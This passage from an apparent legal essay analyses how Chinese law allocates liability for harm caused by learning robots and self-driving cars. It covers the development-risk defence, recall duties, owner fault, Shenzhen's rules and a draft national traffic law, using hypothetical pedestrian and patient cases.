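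Victims therefore need access to the records. China has no general discovery process like the American one, but CMS says a court can order a defendant to produce documents the defendant controls, such as test logs. If the defendant refuses without good reason, the court may accept what the claimant says about the documents. The court can also appoint technical experts. Reversing the burden of proof would matter most when no useful records exist. The designer would then lose for lack of evidence, which would give it good reason to keep records in future.

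Ning and Li also want to treat a breach of ethical norms as a defect. They mention a car that can avoid a child only by crossing a double line, which may break traffic rules. The designer would have to prove that its choice in such a case met a moral standard that reasonable people may dispute. This would make liability much less predictable and is not needed to help a pedestrian whom the robot failed to see.

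### Should fault be the general rule?

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, opposes expanding product liability to cover AI and wants fault to remain the general rule. Wu argues that an activity's danger alone cannot justify strict liability, and that a fault inquiry lets courts examine what each party did. Under Wu's approach, rules on disclosing evidence would reduce the victim's disadvantage, and a provider could not automatically escape liability by blaming a careless user.

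Under a fault rule, the pedestrian could easily lose. The Hangzhou court cleared the chatbot's provider because of its precautions, which according to Dai and colleagues also included strict review of illegal content. A robot company that had taken comparable precautions would owe nothing, even if its software had a serious flaw. It is hard to see why someone hurt by that flaw should be worse off than someone hurt by a defective electric scooter, who could get compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

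Wu's point about danger also applies only partly to product liability, because a dangerous machine creates no liability there unless it has a defect. But it is a good objection to how Yang and Fanaei treat robots that break their own rules. If any unexpected harmful behavior counts as a design defect, designers pay for the general danger of machines that learn. To answer Wu, Yang and Fanaei would need a test for defects under which some misbehaving robots are not defective.

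The case for fault is stronger for AI services, and some Chinese proposals combine the two approaches. In the draft by Zhang and colleagues, a provider is liable if it breached its duties under the law, and a provider of "critical" AI must prove that it was not at fault. The draft also keeps the victim's claim against the producer and the seller of a defective AI product. If the provider is also the producer and seller, the victim may choose which rules to use. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* instead proposes no-fault liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for limited-risk ones and ordinary fault for the rest.

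Wu would also exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI from liability, while Zheng sees no need for a separate open-source defence. This matters for Yang and Fanaei's scheme because part of the robot's software may have been designed by a volunteer who published it for free. A no-fault claim for 200,000 yuan against the volunteer would probably recover little and would discourage others from publishing their work. The manufacturer, which chose to build the code into a robot and sell it, is already liable to the pedestrian under article 1202.

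## Undiscoverable defects, and the liability of owners and users

Product liability in China does not depend on fault, but there are exceptions. According to Shen (2024), in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, article 41 of the Product Quality Law exempts producers from liability for products they never put into circulation and for defects that arose after circulation. A producer is also exempt if it proves that science and technology could not reveal the defect when the product went into circulation. This exception, which lawyers call the development-risk defence, could help the makers of machines that learn. The wording refers to science in general, so a producer cannot rely on the defence just because its own engineers missed a defect that others could have found.

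The usual example of an undiscoverable defect is a medicine whose side effect appears only after years of use. Makers of ordinary machines can seldom use the defence, because a brake works much the same after the sale as it did in the laboratory. A robot that keeps learning may develop dangerous behaviour months after the sale, in a building where it was never tested. The more it learns in use, the less its maker can discover beforehand, so the maker can more easily argue that nobody could have found the defect.

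Yang and Fanaei accept the defence of undiscoverable defects for robots, but with conditions. Before launch, producers must buy insurance and test more thoroughly. If a defect still escapes detection, they must keep monitoring the robot after the sale, a duty known as follow-up observation. Once the defect appears, they must issue warnings and recall the robot in time, or they are liable for the harm.

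The insurance may do less for victims than it seems to, because product liability insurance pays only when the producer is liable. Shen describes a case from Shangluo, in Shaanxi province, in which a firework flew sideways and destroyed a customer's eye. Inspectors had passed a sample from the same series less than three months earlier, but the court still found a defect and held that the producer's insurer should pay. If the producer had proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, neither it nor its insurer would have owed anything. Victims of undiscoverable defects need insurance that pays whether or not anyone is liable, and Yang and Fanaei do not specify whether they mean this kind or product liability insurance.

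### Warning, recall and punitive damages

Yang and Fanaei take the duty to warn and recall from article 46 of the Tort Liability Law. That article required producers and sellers to act promptly when a defect was discovered after the sale, and made them liable for harm if they acted too late or did too little. Article 1206 of the Civil Code keeps this duty and adds stopping sales to the remedies. A company that recalls a product must pay the necessary expenses of the people affected.

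The new article words the liability differently, making a company that fails to act in time liable for the damage that its failure aggravates. A court should count injuries to new victims as part of that damage, because a late recall mainly harms people whom the product had not yet hurt. It should do so even though a manufacturer could argue that such an injury is fresh damage and aggravates nothing.

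The rules on punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss, changed more. Under article 47 of the old law, victims could claim them only from a company that knowingly went on making or selling a defective product, and only for death or serious damage to health. Article 1207 of the code extends them to companies that fail to take effective remedial measures. A firm that stopped selling a dangerous robot but left thousands in use could avoid punitive damages under the old law, but not under the code. Yang and Fanaei do not discuss punitive damages, although the threat of them would serve their aim of steering developers away from danger.

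### Two pedestrians

Suppose a manufacturer puts two identical delivery robots on the market in January. In June one of them hits Gao, who is wearing a reflective rain cape, because its software has learned to treat such capes as puddles. No test known in January could have revealed this fault. In July the manufacturer's engineers reproduce it, but the company does not warn anyone or recall the robots. In October the other robot hits Lin, who is wearing the same kind of cape. Each victim loses 200,000 yuan.

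Lin recovers 200,000 yuan from the manufacturer, and Gao probably recovers nothing. Lin's robot also went on the market in January, so the development-risk defence would have defeated a claim based on the defect alone, but Lin wins because the company knew about the danger from July and did nothing. If Lin's injuries are serious, the code also allows punitive damages. If Lin's robot had gone on the market in August, the defence would have failed because the defect was discoverable by then.

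Gao might try suing the dealer, because article 41 exempts only "the producer" and article 1203 of the code lets a victim claim from the seller. But a blameless dealer that paid Gao might have no right to recover the money from an exempt manufacturer, and a court would probably hesitate to make the dealer bear the loss. The court also can't split the loss between two blameless parties on grounds of fairness, because article 1186 of the code now allows this only where another legal rule provides for it.

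There is a reasonable case for this result, because the threat of liability cannot make a company find a defect that nobody can find, and it might keep useful robots off the market. But Gao did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could have spread the 200,000 yuan over all its customers by charging slightly more. The defence hardly undermines Yang and Fanaei's aim of preventing harm, but it leaves some victims without compensation.

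The outcome is less certain if the manufacturer could have learned of the danger earlier, for example if by May the robots had sent it hundreds of records of near misses with people in capes and nobody had read them. Article 1206 applies once a defect has come to light, which could give an advantage to a manufacturer that doesn't look for defects. A duty of follow-up observation would remove that advantage, and Gao could recover too, if courts treated the manufacturer as knowing whatever proper monitoring would have shown. Yang and Fanaei impose this duty but mention liability only for late warnings and recalls, so they do not settle this case.

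### Can a design defect be undiscoverable?

The defence is strictly compatible with Yang and Fanaei's view that learned rule-breaking is a design defect, though the two seem to conflict. If Gao's robot has a design defect that nobody could have discovered, Gao still loses. Calling the behaviour a design defect only stops the manufacturer from arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

The same conflict arises when a court has to describe the defect. The court could describe it narrowly, as the tendency to mistake reflective capes for puddles. Nobody could have known about that in January, so the defence would succeed. The court could also describe it broadly, as the robot's ability to learn its way past a safety rule. Every engineer in the field knew about that danger, so the defence would fail. Nearly every surprising act of a learning robot would count as undiscoverable under a narrow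 description, and hardly any would under a broad one. Yang and Fanaei describe the defect broadly when they make the designer responsible, which implies that the defence should rarely succeed for learned behaviour, though they do not draw this conclusion.

It would be better to ask which safeguard was missing. If engineers in January already knew how to make a robot stop for any large object it could not identify with confidence, the lack of that safeguard was the defect, and it was discoverable even though nobody had thought of rain capes. If no known safeguard would have prevented the accident, the defence should apply. This would also give designers a reason to build general protections instead of trying to predict each strange situation.

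If legislators added the designer as a defendant, they would have to decide whether the designer also has the defence for undiscoverable defects. Yang and Fanaei, like article 41, mention only the producer. If the designer lacked the defence, Gao could recover the full loss from a separate software company while the manufacturer paid nothing.

In 2024, Zheng proposed restricting the defence by distinguishing AI systems by risk and requiring follow-up observation. Distinguishing by risk would most obviously mean denying the defence to makers of high-risk systems. If delivery robots counted as high-risk, Gao would recover 200,000 yuan, but someone hurt by an undiscoverable defect in a robot vacuum cleaner might not recover damages.

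Regulators can rank robots by how much harm a failure could do, even though they cannot rank them by the likelihood of unknown defects. A surgical robot or a heavy machine on a pavement would then rank high even if it had performed well in tests. The proposal makes sense on that basis, because the most badly injured victims most need compensation. However, makers would have to insure against dangers they cannot describe, and insurers might charge a lot for that.

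### Careless owners

Yang and Fanaei say very little about the people who own and use robots. In a short list of possible defendants, they give one line to owners, whose inattention or carelessness may cause harm. The list cites an Iranian study of robots' civil liability and no Chinese statute. It has no entry for ordinary users and mentions people who possess a robot without owning it only in the entry on hackers. Hospitals that rent robots and nurses who operate them surely need rules of their own.

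For most robots, the ordinary fault rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code would apply. If the manufacturer had issued a warning in July and the restaurant had ignored it, Lin could sue the restaurant for carelessness. The manufacturer might also be liable, because article 1206 requires effective measures, and an email that many owners never open may not be enough when the company could have disabled the robots remotely.

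The rules for motor vehicles are more detailed and give some idea of what counts as carelessness by an owner. According to Shen, article 1209 of the code makes the user of a borrowed or rented vehicle liable for an accident, and the owner pays a share only if also at fault. In one case from Guangxi, a man went to work in another province and left his car and its keys at home. His brother drove the car into an electric vehicle and killed its driver. The court made the owner pay 30 per cent of the damages left after the insurance payment. An owner who left a robot where an untrained person could start it would be similarly careless.

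### Who pays when a car drives itself

Traffic law is more favourable to a pedestrian hit by a car than product liability law is. Under article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays first and the vehicle's side owes the rest. That amount is reduced if the pedestrian was at fault, and if the vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays at most 10 per cent. Shen reports that most scholars see this as no-fault liability, while Yang argued in 2008 for presumed fault. On either view, the pedestrian does not have to prove that the driver was careless or the car defective.

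Yang's 2025 study keeps these rules when the self-driving system is off but relies on a supplemented form of product liability when it is on. Product liability needs supplementing because, on its own, it would leave pedestrians worse off when a computer was driving. A pedestrian hit by an ordinary car need only show that the car hit them, but under product liability alone, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would have to prove a defect in its software and might then face the development-risk defence.

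Shenzhen's regulation avoids this problem by assigning liability according to whether a driver is on board. Under its article 53, as Shen reports, the driver pays the damages for which the vehicle's side is responsible. If there is no driver, the car's owner and manager pay. According to the city's official explanation, whoever has paid may recover from the manufacturer or the seller if the car was defective. This order is the reverse of Yang and Fanaei's, in which the companies pay the victim first. Shen criticises the city for not adequately explaining why drivers and owners should pay first.

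One reason for the rule might be convenience for victims. Pedestrians can identify a car's owner more easily than they can find a fault in its code, and the owner of a robotaxi fleet is usually a company that can afford to pay. The rule is harsher on a private owner who was asleep at home when the car crashed. That owner must pay the victim, prove the defect and then sue a car company. But victims don't have to claim from the owner first. Shen notes that under a Supreme People's Court judicial interpretation, they may claim directly from the producer or the seller if a defect in the car caused the accident.

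Beijing also has a regulation on autonomous vehicles, which took effect in April 2025. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, defended local legislation, arguing that conditions were not yet right for a national law. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a special chapter on self-driving cars. The public could comment on the draft until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

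Like Yang, the draft distinguishes between driving with the system off and driving with it on. With the system off, a self-driving car falls under the same rules as any other car. With it on, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations unless it proves that the technology had nothing to do with them. This rule covers penalties, such as a fine for running a red light, but does not decide who compensates an injured pedestrian. On compensation, the draft largely repeats the present article 76 and refers to the existing liability of producers and sellers for defective vehicles. It does not define the "vehicle's side" for a car that drives itself. The experts Xinhua cites are right that the draft clarifies liability for violations, but it changes little about damages.

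| Rules | Where the line falls | When a person is driving or on board | When the machine is driving or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's 2025 study | System off or on | People are liable under ordinary traffic rules | Product liability applies in principle |
| Shenzhen's regulation | Driver on board or not | The driver pays first | The owner and manager pay first |
| Draft national law, traffic violations only | System off or on | The ordinary rules apply | The manufacturer or importer answers |

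Other parts of the draft should help victims more. Newly Possible's *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial English guide, summarises provisions that would extend compulsory insurance to self-driving cars and let the police retrieve a car's data after a crash. Regulators could also suspend a risky system or order a recall, which would add public supervision to the manufacturer's follow-up observation. These provisions would help less in the earlier examples of the delivery robot, because the draft leaves the rules for driverless work vehicles to government departments.

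The draft treats cars that only assist the driver as ordinary cars, so most drivers today still count as driving the car themselves. Xinhua puts the share of passenger cars with combined driver-assistance functions at 70.5 per cent this year. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court took the same approach in guiding cases on criminal liability. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers remain fully responsible for driving safely after switching such systems on. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that this applies even to a driver who has left the driver's seat.

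Makers of driver-assistance systems can still be liable for defects. Dai and colleagues describe a case in Huaihua in which a customer bought an electric car after reading claims about its automatic emergency braking, which turned out to have serious limitations. The manual stated that the system could not replace the driver, but the court found the system unreasonably dangerous because it was less safe than a consumer could reasonably expect.

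### A failed handover

The on/off line is hardest to apply to Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions but need a person to take over when prompted. In a hypothetical case, such a car approaches roadworks and signals its driver to take the wheel, but the driver is watching a film and doesn't react. Eight seconds later the system switches itself off, and a second after that the car hits a road worker.

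The car created the danger while the system was on, but the system was off at the moment of impact. A literal reading therefore makes this an ordinary traffic accident, and the driver pays. But a rule based only on the moment of impact would reward manufacturers for building systems that switch off just before a crash. Courts should instead consider whether the system or the driver was in control when the danger arose, and whether the handover gave a reasonable person enough time to respond.

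New safety standards will make this easier. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes draft rules that would require a Level 3 car to pull over if its driver fails to respond, and to store data about its automated driving. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that the industry ministry issued the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Yin and Gong (2026) report in *安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* that a system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. That gives courts a benchmark for an "unreasonable danger" in a self-driving car, and breach of a mandatory safety standard is itself a defect. If the final rules include the duty to pull over, a car that hands control to someone watching a film instead of pulling over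 would be defective, even though the system was off when it crashed.

The driver in the example was careless too, so neither side should bear the whole loss. A court could divide it as one in Huzhou did in a case Shen reports. The rider of an electric bicycle hit a pedestrian, and the police held the rider fully responsible. But the bicycle was so heavy and fast that it legally counted as a motor vehicle, and its producer had not warned buyers about this. The court made the rider pay 80 per cent of the damages and the producer 20 per cent. In the road worker's case, the percentages would depend on how clearly and how early the car had signalled for help.

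None of this should delay payment to the road worker, who cannot know whether the system was on. It would be simplest to let the worker claim from the vehicle's side in every case, then use the car's data to decide who bears the final loss.

### Humanoid robots under shared control

There may be no moment when control of a humanoid robot passes from a person to the machine. For example, a care worker tells the robot to lift a patient out of bed, and its software decides where and how hard to grip. A technician watching through its cameras may take over one arm for a few seconds. If the patient then falls, whether the system was on does not determine who is liable, because the software and both people were controlling the robot during the lift.

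Zheng's approach is a more useful starting point. He distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one, and asks whether the user's conduct or the machine's autonomous behaviour displaced the other as the cause of the harm. In the example, a court would have to ask this about each decision. If the care worker ignored a clear weight limit, the worker was at fault. If the robot gripped too weakly on a permitted lift, the likely cause is a defect. If the technician moved the arm the wrong way, the error was human, but the technician's employer would normally pay under article 1191 of the code. The manufacturer may therefore be liable if it employs the technician, even though the robot had no defect.

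When several of these mistakes combine, a court could divide the loss as the Huzhou court did. The patient would still be in a weaker position than a pedestrian hit by a car, because the traffic rules and compulsory motor insurance do not cover robots in the home. The patient must prove either a defect or somebody's carelessness, and the evidence will often be in the manufacturer's records. The draft traffic law would give the police access to a self-driving car's data after a crash, but it would not help a patient dropped by a robot at home.
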